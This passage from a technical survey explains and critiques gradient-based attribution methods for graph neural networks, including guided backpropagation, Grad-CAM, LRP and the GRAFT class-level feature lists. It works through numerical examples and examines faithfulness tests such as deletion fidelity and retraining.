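Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to all four entries of X. The second hidden unit then stays active about 81% of the time, and the average class B gradient shrinks from (−3, 9) to about (−2.4, 7.3). SmoothGrad's scores are still slopes, averaged over the neighbourhood of the input, which is reasonable when nearby inputs are realistic. Multiplying these scores by the features gives a total of about 4.9, so completeness no longer holds.

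*Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (2025), a study of ecological networks, sets the noise for each feature according to that feature's range of values, which is sensible for measurements with different units. Noise is harder to justify on Cora. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1 across 1,433 word entries has a typical length of 3.8, while the feature vector of a paper with 18 words has length 4.2. The noisy copies are therefore nearly as far from the original paper as an empty paper is, and they contain small positive or negative amounts of every word in the dictionary.

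### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Besides blocking derivatives at closed ReLUs, it blocks any negative derivative that arrives from the layer above:

G = 0 wherever S ≤ 0 or G < 0.

Guided backpropagation is meant to keep only the features that excite units which raise the class score. The result often looks cleaner, but it is no longer the derivative of any particular function. For v's class A logit, the derivatives arriving at the hidden layer are 0.5 and −0.5. Guided backpropagation removes the −0.5 and gives (1, 0.5) for each node, while the exact gradient is (1.5, −1). The second feature now appears to support class A, but deleting it from v raises the class A logit from 0.5 to 1.

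For class B, no negative derivative reaches the hidden layer, so the guided result is (−3, 9), the same as the gradient. The guided result can include negative scores because there is no ReLU at the input.

Libraries make the method as easy to run as any other. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses Captum to run it on graph networks, alongside plain gradients and gradient times input. The paper describes the output as sharper and more interpretable, but sharper output is not a reason to trust the signs of the contributions.

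### Grad-CAM on hidden layers

Grad-CAM scores nodes using a hidden layer instead of the input. It was designed for images, and *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to GCNs. The paper also adapted the saliency maps mentioned earlier and excitation backpropagation, which passes scores back through positive weights only. Its networks classified whole graphs, and its formulas give a score for each node.

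For hidden column k, Grad-CAM first averages the class score's derivative over all n nodes, then uses these averages to weight each node's hidden values:

αₖ = (1/n) × Σ ∂z/∂H[a, k], summed over all nodes a,

score[a] = ReLU(Σ αₖ H[a, k]), summed over all columns k.

Averaging the derivatives over the nodes does no harm at the last hidden layer of a network that feeds that layer's values directly into an average over the nodes, because the derivative for a given column is the same at every node. It causes problems in node classification, where only nodes near the target have nonzero derivatives. For example, a third node, w, with features (0, 1) and no links to u or v, would have hidden values (1, 3). The class B derivatives for v's logit are (0, 3) at u and v and (0, 0) at w, so the averages are (0, 2). Grad-CAM then gives u and v a score of 2 each and w a score of 6, even though w can't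 affect the prediction.

Multiplying each node's hidden values by that node's own derivatives fixes this. In the example, it gives scores of 3 for u, 3 for v and 0 for w. These scores still describe the nodes after the first round of mixing, when much of the value stored at u has come from v, so they can't recover the contributions of −3 from u's feature and 9 from v's.

The choice of layer therefore matters. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (Jaume, Pati and colleagues, 2020) averages the Grad-CAM maps from all three layers of a network that classifies breast tissue, to get smoother scores for each cell. Averaging makes sense when the explanation only needs to highlight a region. On Cora, it would combine three scores in which "this paper" has a different meaning each time, and it still would not identify any words.

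### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit itself and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. If column k of node a has a relevance of R[a, k], its share for column j of node b is

R[a, k] × (Â[a, b] H[b, j] W[j, k]) / (the sum of such products over all b and j).

The fractions add up to 1, so the total doesn't change from layer to layer. In a ReLU network without biases, this basic rule gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input.

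The more common versions change the weights. LRP-γ replaces each weight W with W + γ × max(0, W), which makes positive weights count for more. In the two-node network, the second hidden unit receives −0.5 from u's first feature and 1.5 from v's second. With γ = 1, the 1.5 becomes 3, and the two features' fractions of the total change from −0.5 and 1.5 to −0.2 and 1.2. Their scores for v's class B logit are then −1.2 and 7.2 instead of −3 and 9. As γ grows, the scores approach 0 and 6, the same values excitation backpropagation would give.

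Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, prefer LRP because gradients become noisy in deep networks and gradient times input does not account for all of the prediction when the network has biases. Both problems are real, but noise from depth is less of a concern for a GCN on Cora, which usually has two or three layers.

However, LRP lacks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks that, for non-negative inputs, reduce to ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂), which are always equal. At x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, a version of LRP that leaves the bias out of the sum gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients from zero give (1.5, −0.5) for both. LRP's parameter γ also doesn't correspond to anything in the network, so a user can make negative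 contributions almost disappear by increasing it.

### Scores for walks through the graph

Schnake and colleagues extend LRP so that it scores walks instead of single nodes. A walk lists the node that information occupies at each layer. Their method, GNN-LRP, keeps the relevance of each walk separate on the way back. For v's class B logit there are four walks:

| Walk (input, hidden layer, output) | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
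| --- | --- | --- |
| u, u, v | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| u, v, v | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| v, u, v | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| v, v, v | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 |

The third walk is the round trip that Xie and Lu thought gradient methods missed. Half of v's own contribution passes through u, which v's single score of 9 doesn't show. Adding up the contributions of the walks that start at a node gives that node's score.

Walk scores are most useful when a combination of nodes matters. Schnake and colleagues give the example of sentiment in a sentence, where a word such as "not" changes the effect of its neighbours. They tested the scores by adding nodes to an empty graph in the recommended order and averaging the network's output along the way, so higher is better:

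| Network | Gradient version of the walk scores | GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN, artificial graphs | 1.86 | 2.72 | 2.65 | 0.75 |
| GCN, sentence sentiment | 19.95 | 20.05 | 20.23 | 15.27 |

They conclude that GNN-LRP is systematically the best method in their benchmark. On the sentiment task, GNNExplainer did slightly better by this measure, but GNN-LRP did better on the companion test, in which they removed nodes while trying to keep the output stable. LRP's advantage over gradients was large on the artificial graphs and very small on the sentences.

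Each walk needs its own forward and backward pass, and the number of walks multiplies with each layer. Later methods avoid listing every walk. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) adds up the relevance of walks inside a chosen part of the graph, and *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) finds the most relevant walks in polynomial instead of exponential time. If only a score for each word is needed, a single backward pass is enough.

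### The infection experiment

Baldassarre and Azizpour compared three of these methods in 2019 on a problem with a known rule. Each graph represents a group of people, some sick and some immune. A sick person infects everyone they are directly linked to, unless that person is immune or the link is virtual. The network predicts who will be sick after one step. It learned the rule from 100,000 random graphs of up to 30 people.

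They explained its predictions with sensitivity analysis (the plain gradient, with its sign kept for individual features), guided backpropagation and LRP. The clearest difference came from an immune person with a sick neighbour, whom the network correctly predicted would stay healthy:

- Sensitivity analysis gave a negative score to the person's immunity, meaning that less immunity would make infection more likely.
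- Guided backpropagation highlighted the sick neighbour and missed the immunity, whose gradient is negative.
- LRP attributed most of the healthy prediction to the immune person's own features, with weak contributions from the neighbours in the other direction.

Guided backpropagation therefore highlighted a reason to expect infection, although the network predicted that the person would be healthy. Sensitivity analysis was correct, but it described a change that would alter the outcome, which also made some of its explanations sound odd. For another person, who caught the disease, it assigned high relevance to their own initial state, because being sicker at the start would have made the network more confident that they would end up sick. LRP instead gave positive scores to the sick neighbour and the direct link, and a negative score to the person's initial healthy state.

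Baldassarre and Azizpour found the LRP explanations more natural. This depends partly on their encoding, which represented yes and no as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so "not sick" could receive relevance. With a 1/0 encoding like Cora's, both LRP and gradient times input would give "not sick" zero relevance. Under their 1/−1 encoding, a zero baseline would mean halfway between yes and no instead of "absent."

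The experiment is early evidence that the methods measure different things even when the network predicts correctly. It is weaker evidence that LRP is better, because the researchers judged individual cases by eye and did not count how often each method identified the true cause.

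## Combining scores across features, nodes and classes

On Cora, the table of scores for a single prediction has 3.9 million entries. Most people want something much shorter, such as the neighbours that mattered most or the top twenty words for a class. A program has to merge entries to produce such a list, and the way it merges them can change the ranking.

### Four ways to shrink a row

A node's row of scores can be combined into a single number in at least four ways: the signed sum, the sum of absolute values, the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or the largest absolute value.

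In the two-node network each node has only one active feature, so the contributions within a row can't cancel. To see cancellation, change u's features from (1, 0) to (3, 1) and leave v's at (0, 1). The average row is then (1.5, 1), both hidden units stay active, and v's class B logit rises from 6 to 9. The gradient is still (−3, 9) at both nodes, so gradient times input gives:

| Node | Contributions | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Euclidean norm | Maximum |
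| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | (−9, 9) | 0 | 18 | 12.7 | 9 |
| v | (0, 9) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The signed sum ranks v first, the absolute sum and the norm rank u first, and the maximum gives a tie.

Deleting both of u's features leaves the logit at 9, which matches the signed sum of 0. But deleting only the first raises the logit to 18, and deleting only the second lowers it to 0. The signed sum is therefore correct for the node as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the logit depends on each feature. Keeping separate totals for each node's positive and negative scores avoids most of this problem. Node u would then have totals of 9 and −9, and v would have 9 and 0.

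With raw gradients, the four numbers describe the effects of small changes instead. For a row of (−3, 9):

| Reduction | Value | Meaning for small changes to the row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed sum | 6 | Rate of change when every feature rises equally |
| Absolute sum | 12 | Largest effect if each feature can move by up to one small unit |
| Euclidean norm | 9.5 | Largest effect if the whole row moves one small unit in a straight line |
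| Maximum | 9 | Largest effect of moving one feature by one small unit |

The signed sum of gradients is hard to justify. On Cora, it would measure the effect of adding a little of every word in the dictionary to a paper, which is not useful to know. Signed sums make more sense for contributions.

Long rows can also make the absolute sum and the norm rank nodes differently. Suppose one paper has a single nonzero gradient entry of 3 and another has 1,433 entries of 0.01. The absolute sums are 3 and 14.3, but the norms are 3 and 0.38. Since raw gradients on Cora are nonzero for nearly every word, an absolute sum can consist mostly of small responses to words the paper doesn't contain.

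Any reduction should come after the backward pass to avoid the sign error that one reading of Xie and Lu's rules produces.

### One score per node

Scoring each node requires the neighbours' rows as well as the target's. StellarGraph's tutorial takes the signed sum of integrated gradients for every node within two steps of its target paper. All 202 of these nodes, including the target, get a nonzero score. The tutorial then sets each node's features to zero in turn and compares the change in probability with the node's score. A signed sum is the natural choice for this comparison because zeroing the features also treats the node as a whole. However, the tutorial only compares two plots by eye, and describes them as "quite consistent".

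The absolute sum that Xu and colleagues describe avoids cancellation, but it may mostly reflect how well each node is connected to the target.

Chemists often use the Euclidean norm, with atoms as the nodes. Lu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Ocular Toxicity of Prostaglandin F2α Analogs*, trained a three-layer GCN to predict whether a molecule is toxic to the eye. They applied it to latanoprost, a glaucoma drug, and three of its impurities. Each atom has 37 features, which describe its element, its bonds, its charge and so on. The atom's score is

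S_i = the Euclidean norm of ∂p/∂x_i,

where p is the predicted probability of toxicity and x_i is the atom's row of features.

The highest scores fell on the hydroxyl groups of one side chain, the double bond and the acid or ester group of the other, and the polar groups on the core. The benzene ring scored low. Lu and colleagues link the highlighted groups to ocular toxicity, but a norm is never negative, so a group that lowers the predicted toxicity could also score high. The norm also combines the effects of quite different changes to an atom. Part of an oxygen atom's score, for example, is the model's response to making it slightly more like bromine. Gradient times input, summed over the features each atom has, would keep the sign and exclude the bromine term.

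Differentiating the probability also shrinks the scores for confident predictions, which matters when comparing molecules. The model gave latanoprost a probability of 0.9956 and latanoprost acid 0.9918, so the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.0044 for latanoprost and 0.0081 for the acid. If an atom had the same effect on the log-odds in both molecules, its score would be almost twice as large in the acid.

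Two of the impurities differ from latanoprost only in the three-dimensional arrangement of their atoms, which the input doesn't encode. The model therefore gave all three compounds the same probability, 0.9956, and their atom scores must be identical too. In human corneal cells, the concentration that halved viability was 86 µM for one impurity, 107 µM for the other and 113 µM for latanoprost. Lu and colleagues treat the difference as a trend because they did not test it statistically. If the difference is real, these scores can't explain it, however they are combined.

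### One score per feature

Summing a column gives that feature's total contribution to one prediction. In the modified example, the totals are −9 for the first feature and 9 + 9 = 18 for the second. Keeping only v's own row gives 0 and 9, which leaves out the first feature's contribution because only u has that feature.

A column total adds the score for "reinforcement" in the target paper to the score for the same word in a cited paper. That is reasonable for finding which words the network responds to, but it can't show whether the network classified the target paper by its own words or by its neighbours'. Reporting the target's row and the neighbours' total separately would show this, and the backward pass has already computed both.

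Scores cancel less often when summed down a column (one word across papers) than along a row (one paper across words). If the ReLUs in each layer are in the same state at every node, the rows of the gradient are positive multiples of one another, so a word has the same sign wherever it occurs. A word can support the class in one paper and oppose it in another only if the two papers' effects pass through hidden units in different states.

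When a program adds gradients across classes, the sum may not describe any of them. For v's logits in the original two-node network, the second feature has a gradient of −1 for class A and 9 for class B, which sum to 8. The formula of Kim and colleagues has the same problem. Keeping a separate column for each class avoids it. For Cora, a table of features by classes has 10,031 entries, which is still small enough to search.

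### Averaging over people, and differentiating the loss

Scoring a feature across a whole dataset requires averaging over many predictions, and the result depends on whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging. If a feature's gradient is 5 in half the predictions and −5 in the other half, the mean absolute value is 5, but the absolute value of the mean is 0.

In *Prior knowledge informs graph neural networks to improve phenotype prediction from proteomics*, Ghosh Dastidar, Fridell and colleagues (2025) average each node's absolute gradient over the people in the test set. They predict glycated haemoglobin, a marker of diabetes, from protein levels in blood samples from nearly 37,000 UK Biobank participants, about a quarter of whom are in the test set. Every person has the same graph, in which links join proteins to sets of proteins with a shared function. Each node has only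 one feature, so there are no scores to combine across features.

However, they differentiate the loss rather than the prediction. With a squared-error loss, a true value of y and a prediction of ŷ,

∂(ŷ − y)²/∂x = 2(ŷ − y) × ∂ŷ/∂x.

The prediction error therefore acts as a weight. A person whose value the model predicts perfectly adds nothing to any protein's score, however strongly the prediction depends on that protein. In this invented example with two people and two proteins, the weighting reverses the ranking:

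| | Prediction error | Absolute gradient of prediction, protein P | Absolute gradient of prediction, protein Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean for the prediction | | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean for the loss | | 2.4 | 4.1 |

The same happens in classification. In the two-node network, if v's true class is B, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to v's features is about (0.018, −0.041). If the true class is A, it is about (−4.5, 10). The network and its prediction are the same in both cases, but v would count about 245 times as much in an average when it is misclassified. The signs also need care, because a positive loss gradient means that increasing the feature would increase the loss.

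Loss gradients help find what drives a model's mistakes, but the gradient of the prediction is the right one for explaining the prediction itself. It also doesn't require the true value.

Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues found high scores for protein sets related to fatty acid binding and to dipeptidyl peptidase activity, which includes established targets of diabetes drugs. Among single proteins, they mention SHBG, which earlier studies had associated with type 2 diabetes. These results are encouraging, but the set scores call for some caution because every set node starts from the same constant, so its gradient describes a change that never occurs in the data. A set can also score highly because it is well connected to many proteins. The team trained networks with shuffled protein names to check whether real biology improved the predictions, and these networks would also be a good control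 for the set rankings.

The figure caption describes the bars both as mean absolute gradients and as the magnitude of the mean gradient. For the gradient of a loss, these could differ greatly. A protein that always raises the prediction has a positive loss gradient when the prediction is too high and a negative one when it is too low, so the signed values would largely cancel when averaged. The methods section describes taking absolute values before averaging, which is the better choice.

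### Word lists for each class

Sahoo and Mishra's *GRAFT*, published in May 2026, combines scores into a list of important features for each class. It works in four steps:

1. For each class, choose ten example nodes that differ as much as possible. The first is the node whose last hidden values are closest to the class average. Each later one is the node farthest from its nearest already chosen example.
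2. Compute integrated gradients for each example's class logit, with 50 steps from an all-zero baseline.
3. Average the absolute scores over the ten examples and rank the features.
4. Give the top 15 features to a language model, which writes a short description of the class.

Sahoo and Mishra say they adapted their way of choosing example nodes from *GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025). *GnnXemplar* also explains whole classes through example nodes and written rules, but it focuses on graph structure. Sahoo and Mishra describe global explanation by feature as unexplored, although Kim and colleagues had published feature lists for Cora's classes in 2023.

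For a 0-or-1 word feature, the average in step 3 is a product of two numbers:

class score of a word = share of examples containing it × its average absolute score in those examples.

This follows from the zero baseline, which gives absent words a score of zero. A word that scores 0.2 in each of all ten examples therefore ties with a word that scores 2 in only one. The result still depends on word frequency, even though the method is supposed to improve on counting words.

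The product also explains why the choice of average matters so much. Sahoo and Mishra kept only the top 20 features and measured how well a GCN still classified the nodes:

| Dataset | Mean | Median | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 0.793 | 0.338 | 0.741 |
| CiteSeer | 0.673 | 0.358 | 0.595 |
| Wisconsin | 0.286 | 0.314 | 0.268 |

CiteSeer is a citation network like Cora, and Wisconsin is a small network of university web pages. A word's median score is zero unless at least half of the examples contain it. Few words are that common in Cora, so most of the dictionary has a median score of zero. The maximum ignores frequency, so a word can rank highly because of one unusual paper.

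Sahoo and Mishra also tried giving more weight to examples that the network classified confidently. Retained accuracy on Cora rose from 0.797 to 0.813. They report a gain of more than 0.005 on nine of 13 datasets, but their table shows a gain that large on seven.

### What the absolute values hide

*GRAFT* claims in its first remark that a class's scores add up to the average difference between the logit at the examples and at the baseline. That would be true of signed scores, but it is true of absolute scores only if every averaged score is non-negative.

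The original two-node network is a counterexample. If both nodes are examples of class B and only each example's own features are scaled, as in *GRAFT*'s formula, the score is −3 for u's first feature and 6 for v's second. The signed averages, −1.5 and 3, add up to 1.5, which is the correct average difference, but the absolute averages, 1.5 and 3, add up to 4.5.

The missing signs are a bigger problem than the broken sum. A word with a high score on the theory list could be evidence against theory in the papers that contain it. The prompt in step 4 gives the language model no way to identify such words, because it presents every word as important for classifying nodes into the class. Listing positive and negative contributions separately would fix this with no extra computation.

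Sahoo and Mishra also define a contrastive score, meant to find words specific to a class, which is a word's score in that class minus its highest score in any other. But a word that strongly supports theory in theory papers and strongly opposes rule learning in rule-learning papers could get a contrastive score near zero, although it separates the two classes well.

### Whose words count

The lists omit words that occur only in an example's neighbours, because *GRAFT*'s formula changes only the example's own row and keeps only that row's scores. The paper says that integrated gradients capture features "contributing through higher-order neighborhood effects". This is true of the example's own words, whose effects can pass through a neighbour and return, but not of words that occur only in a neighbour.

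Counting only a paper's own features may leave out most of the influence on Cora. If a paper has three links and each linked paper has three other links, the random-walk theorem implies that the first paper's own features account for only about 21% of the expected influence in a two-layer network with true averaging.

The ranking considers only a paper's own words, but the accuracy test seems to delete words throughout the graph, including those of the paper's neighbours. With only 20 random words kept, the GCN did about as well on Cora as guessing among seven classes. It should have done much better if the neighbours had kept all their words, because about 81% of Cora's links join papers of the same class. Column totals over all the rows would match the test better, though they may give a similar ranking on Cora, where linked papers share topics.

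### Frequent words do almost as well

The most informative comparison is with the words that are most frequent in each class, a list that requires no network at all:

| Dataset and network | GRAFT | Frequent features | Random features | 1 / number of classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora, GCN | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.153 | 0.143 |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 0.806 | 0.683 | 0.344 | 0.333 |
| Coauthor-CS, GraphSAGE | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.068 | 0.067 |
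| Computers, GraphSAGE | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.124 | 0.100 |
| Squirrel, GAT | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.202 | 0.200 |

The nodes are papers on diabetes in PubMed, computer scientists in Coauthor-CS, Amazon products in Computers and Wikipedia pages in Squirrel. GraphSAGE and GAT are other common graph neural networks.

GRAFT's lead over the frequency result on Cora is 0.020, but it may be smaller. The paper labels this comparison as a single training run with seed 0, but the GRAFT scores match its averages over five runs. Elsewhere, the paper gives GRAFT's seed 0 score on Cora as 0.775. If the frequency result does come from seed 0, the fair comparison is 0.775 against 0.773. GRAFT's larger lead on PubMed has the same problem.

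It is also unclear what these numbers measure. The paper defines them as the fraction of the network's accuracy that remains, but the random results are close to one divided by the number of classes, which suggests plain accuracy averaged over classes. If so, the GCN classifies 79.3% of Cora correctly with the selected words, nearly as much as an ordinary GCN does with all of them.

The results may be less impressive than they look, because each class has its own list of 20 words. If the test keeps only theory words when classifying theory papers, the remaining words already indicate the correct class. Frequent words would have the same advantage and random words would not, which fits the results. Applying one combined list to every paper would rule this out.

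In a separate test, Sahoo and Mishra trained a logistic regression, a classifier that does not use links, on the selected features. On Cora it reached 0.496 with GRAFT's features, 0.486 with frequent ones and 0.468 with all of them. They report that GRAFT beats frequency on four of six datasets, but the full table in the appendix shows it doing so on five of ten. Because the test measures whether a different model can use the features, it provides little evidence about what the graph network relied on.

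### Integrated gradients and the choice of examples

Sahoo and Mishra also tried replacing integrated gradients with gradient times input. In a single training run, integrated gradients did better in nine of 12 combinations of dataset and network and tied in the other three. The difference was small for the GCN on Cora but large for some other networks. For GIN, another graph network, retained accuracy on Cora was 0.718 with integrated gradients and 0.405 with gradient times input. For the GCN on CiteSeer, retained accuracy was 0.627 and 0.533, respectively.

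For the GCN, the difference probably comes from biases, which the paper describes as the default, and from holding the neighbours fixed. Either is enough to make the two methods give different results for a logit.

The elaborate choice of examples seems to help less. Ten randomly chosen examples per class gave slightly higher retained accuracy on all three datasets tested, including 0.776 against 0.756 on Cora. Sahoo and Mishra prefer their method because it always returns the same list for a given trained network, while lists from different random choices overlapped little. But fixing the random choice would also make the list reproducible.

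On Cora, two lists from different random sets of ten papers shared only about six of their 20 words, so ten papers are too few to represent a class. Choosing the most dissimilar papers doesn't solve this, because it gives outliers as much weight as typical papers. The paper's proof that the examples approximate the whole class assumes that each example represents the same number of nodes, but the selection procedure doesn't ensure this.

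Averaging over every paper would avoid the choice. Seventy examples took about 28 seconds on one processor core, so all 2,708 papers would take roughly 18 minutes.

### Finding a planted feature

*GRAFT*'s main experiment tests whether the method can find a planted shortcut. The researchers added a feature that was 1 for 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of all other nodes, then trained a new network. GRAFT ranked the planted feature in the top three for that class in all 11 combinations of dataset and network, and first in nine. On Cora, they also raised the feature's error rate to as much as 40% and report that it stayed in the top 20.

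Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that counting features would also find this one, because it is so common in the target class. They argue that the gradient adds evidence that the network uses it. A nonzero gradient does show that the output responds to the feature, but the score also includes the feature's frequency, which could account for most of a high rank.

A better test would distinguish a feature's presence in the data from the model's use of it. One could shuffle the planted column during training, so that it carries no information, and restore its link with the class only when computing explanations. Counting would still rank the feature near the top, but a method that measures use should rank it much lower.

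The planted feature also appeared in the top 20 for 29 of the 44 other classes. Sahoo and Mishra attribute this to the network relying on the feature beyond the target class. Taking absolute values may also have contributed, because a node from another class that has the feature probably gets a large negative score for it, which becomes positive in the average. The network may also treat such a node as unusual, which would make a procedure that selects dissimilar nodes more likely to choose it.

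### Lists from different training runs

A useful list should not change much when someone retrains the network. Sahoo and Mishra trained each network with five random seeds and compared the top-20 lists using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both lists by the number in either. For the GCN:

| Dataset | Jaccard index | Approximate number of shared features |
| --- | --- | --- |
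| Cora | 0.902 | 19 of 20 |
| CiteSeer | 0.292 | 9 of 20 |
| Squirrel | 0.038 | 1 or 2 of 20 |

The Cora result is an outlier, since the other three networks scored between 0.206 and 0.334 on the same data. It may not reflect five independent runs. The GCN's retained accuracy on Cora was 0.680 with the top ten features and 0.338 with the median, both with a standard deviation of 0.000, but separately trained networks rarely agree to three decimal places. The main result, 0.793 with a standard deviation of 0.009, would match one run at 0.775 and four at 0.797. An appendix gives the overlap for the same setup as exactly 1. These results would make sense if most of the runs had used the same trained network.

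A useless list of features can also have high overlap. GIN had a perfect index of 1 on Squirrel, which the paper's conclusion cites as a strength. But its retained accuracy was exactly 0.200, which is chance level for five classes, and removing the top features had almost no effect. If the scores were all tied, perhaps at zero, a program would return the same 20 features every time.

Different kinds of network also had only modest overlap in their top words. On Cora, at least three of the four networks shared only 28.6% of a top-20 list, or about six words. A class list therefore describes one trained network and may reveal little about the class itself.

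### Descriptions in words

The final step, in which a language model describes each class from a list of words and scores, adds more errors. The printed description of Cora's rule learning class includes "decision tree" among the leading features, though each Cora feature is a single word. The description of CiteSeer's database class includes a claim about how stable its list is across seeds, which the model could not have worked out from that input.

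Human raters scored 34 descriptions for accuracy, and the average for each dataset was between 4.38 and 4.79 out of 5. The raters saw the class name, the top five features and the description, so they could judge whether the description suited the class but not whether the network used those words. The highest ratings went to the three datasets whose features, according to the paper, are named only by numbers. Sahoo and Mishra did not include descriptions based on shuffled features, which would have shown how much a plausible class name can raise a description's rating.

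## Testing whether the scores match what the model uses

When raters find an explanation convincing, they are judging its plausibility. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes faithfulness, a different property, as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. Jaume and colleagues, for example, assess plausibility when they rate explanations by whether the highlighted cell nuclei differ between cancer subtypes in properties that pathologists use, such as size and shape. This favours explanations a pathologist can follow, so if a network relied on how each hospital stains its slides, a faithful explanation would score badly.

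### Deleting features and keeping them

The most common test of faithfulness deletes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the class probability falls. Li and colleagues define this as

fidelity = p(c | full input) − p(c | input without the explanation),

where c is the class the network predicts from the full input. The retention test does the reverse. It keeps only the top features, and a good explanation should leave the probability almost unchanged. Li and colleagues write both tests for links, but they work the same way for features.

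In the two-node network, deleting v's second feature lowers v's class B probability from 0.996 to 0.27, so its fidelity is 0.73. Keeping only that feature gives a probability of 0.99995. The feature passes both tests, but many explanations pass only one, because deletion measures whether features are necessary and retention measures whether they are sufficient. If either of two words in a paper is enough to identify its class, each word is sufficient but neither is necessary. The reverse is true if the words identify the class only as a pair.

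Li and colleagues got conflicting results from two tests on Cora. They explained a GAT with GNNExplainer and with GraphMask, which learns which links to drop in each layer. GNNExplainer had the higher fidelity (0.45 against 0.23). But when they kept only the links each method selected, accuracy fell by 22 percentage points with GNNExplainer and by one point with GraphMask.

### Faults in the fidelity formulas

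Fidelity measures changes in probability, so it can miss effects on confident predictions. In the two-node network, the class B logit minus the class A logit is 5.5. Deleting v's second feature lowers this difference to −1, and deleting u's first feature raises it to 10. These changes, 6.5 and 4.5, are similar in size, but the probability of class B changes by 0.73 in the first case and only 0.004 in the second, so u's feature seems irrelevant.

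The order of deletion also has to account for the sign of the scores. Gradient times input gives u's feature a score of −3, correctly indicating that it opposes class B, so deleting it slightly raises the probability of class B. A test that deletes features in order of absolute score, and counts only a drop in probability as a success, would record this rise as a failure.

Li and colleagues point out that removing the same percentage of links affects nodes differently. Removing half may change the prediction for a node with few neighbours but not for one with many. The same applies to words, since deleting five matters more for a paper with nine words than for one with 27.

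Another problem with their retention measure is that it compares predictions with the true labels. If the network misclassifies a paper and the explanation alone leads to the correct class, the measure goes up, although a faithful explanation would reproduce the mistake. This seems to have happened on Cora with GCNII, a deep variant of the GCN. With only the links GNNExplainer selected, the network was 1.9 points more accurate than with the whole graph.

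Li and colleagues propose a replacement that uses the model's own probability:

explanation confidence = 1 − |p(full input) − p(explanation only)| / p(full input).

The measure becomes negative whenever the explanation more than doubles the probability, contrary to the claim that it always lies between 0 and 1. For example, a rise from 0.4 to 0.9 gives −0.25.

Some methods also optimise the quantity that the test measures. Jaume and colleagues call fidelity unsatisfactory partly because GNNExplainer searches for an explanation that reproduces the network's prediction. A high retention score for GNNExplainer then mostly shows that the search worked. Gradient methods don't optimise retention, so comparing methods on retention alone would be biased against them.

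### Deletion creates inputs the network never saw

A larger problem with every version of the deletion test is that the network never trained on inputs with the top features missing, so its output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because those features mattered.

Kipf and Welling, for example, scale Cora so that every row in the training data adds up to 1. In a paper with 18 words, each word then has a value of 1/18. If we delete nine words and leave the other values alone, the row adds up to 1/2, which never occurs in the training data. If we rescale the row, the remaining nine values double, and the test measures the effect of that increase along with the effect of the deletion.

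*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) replaces masked features with values shuffled within the same graph instead of setting them to zero. It leaves the links unchanged and averages the predictions over ten shuffles. The paper warns that distribution shift may still affect the results, and uses them only to compare methods under the same procedure.

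*Measuring What Matters* takes the replacement values from the medoid (a typical member) of another class. It replaces features in order of their scores until the prediction changes or 100 features have been replaced. The number of replacements is called effective compactness, and lower is better.

Replacing a node's features adds evidence as well as removing it. In the two-node network, zeroing v's features lowers the difference between the logits from 5.5 to −1. Replacing them with u's features lowers it to −2, because v now also has a feature that favours class A. In a larger network, a prediction may flip because of the new words rather than the loss of the old ones. *Measuring What Matters* acknowledges a related problem with classes that consist of several distinct clusters. The medoid of such a class may be far from the papers most similar to the target, in which case replacements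 push the prediction in no consistent direction.

### Retraining the network

Another way to avoid strange inputs is to train a new network on the altered data. Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024) brought this test from images to graphs in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*. They trained one set of networks on only the most important links in each graph and another on only the least important, then tested both on the original graphs. They scored the links with four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer, and used random scores as a control.

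A method looks good only if it passes both versions of the test. Adding the links it ranks highest should raise accuracy quickly, and adding those it ranks lowest should raise it slowly. On an artificial dataset called BA-2Motifs, Grad-CAM passed the first version with a GCN but failed the second, because it had ranked some useful links among the lowest. GNNExplainer did about as well as random scores in most of the experiments.

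Rezaei and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions when the retrained network classifies the test graphs badly, because the remaining links may be uninformative or the training may have gone wrong. If the network classifies them well, the remaining links must have been informative.

Features can also affect the results of a test meant to measure the importance of links. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations, a network trained with hardly any of the links still reached 65% accuracy because the atoms' features remained. When the researchers also removed atoms that had lost all their links, accuracy fell to 17%. This is far below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes, so the stripped molecules may have misled the network.

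The main weakness of retraining is that it tests the data more than the original model. Suppose two words always occur together and the original network uses only the first. If we delete that word and retrain, the new network can learn to use the second, and accuracy stays the same. We might then conclude that the first word was unimportant, though the original network depended on it.

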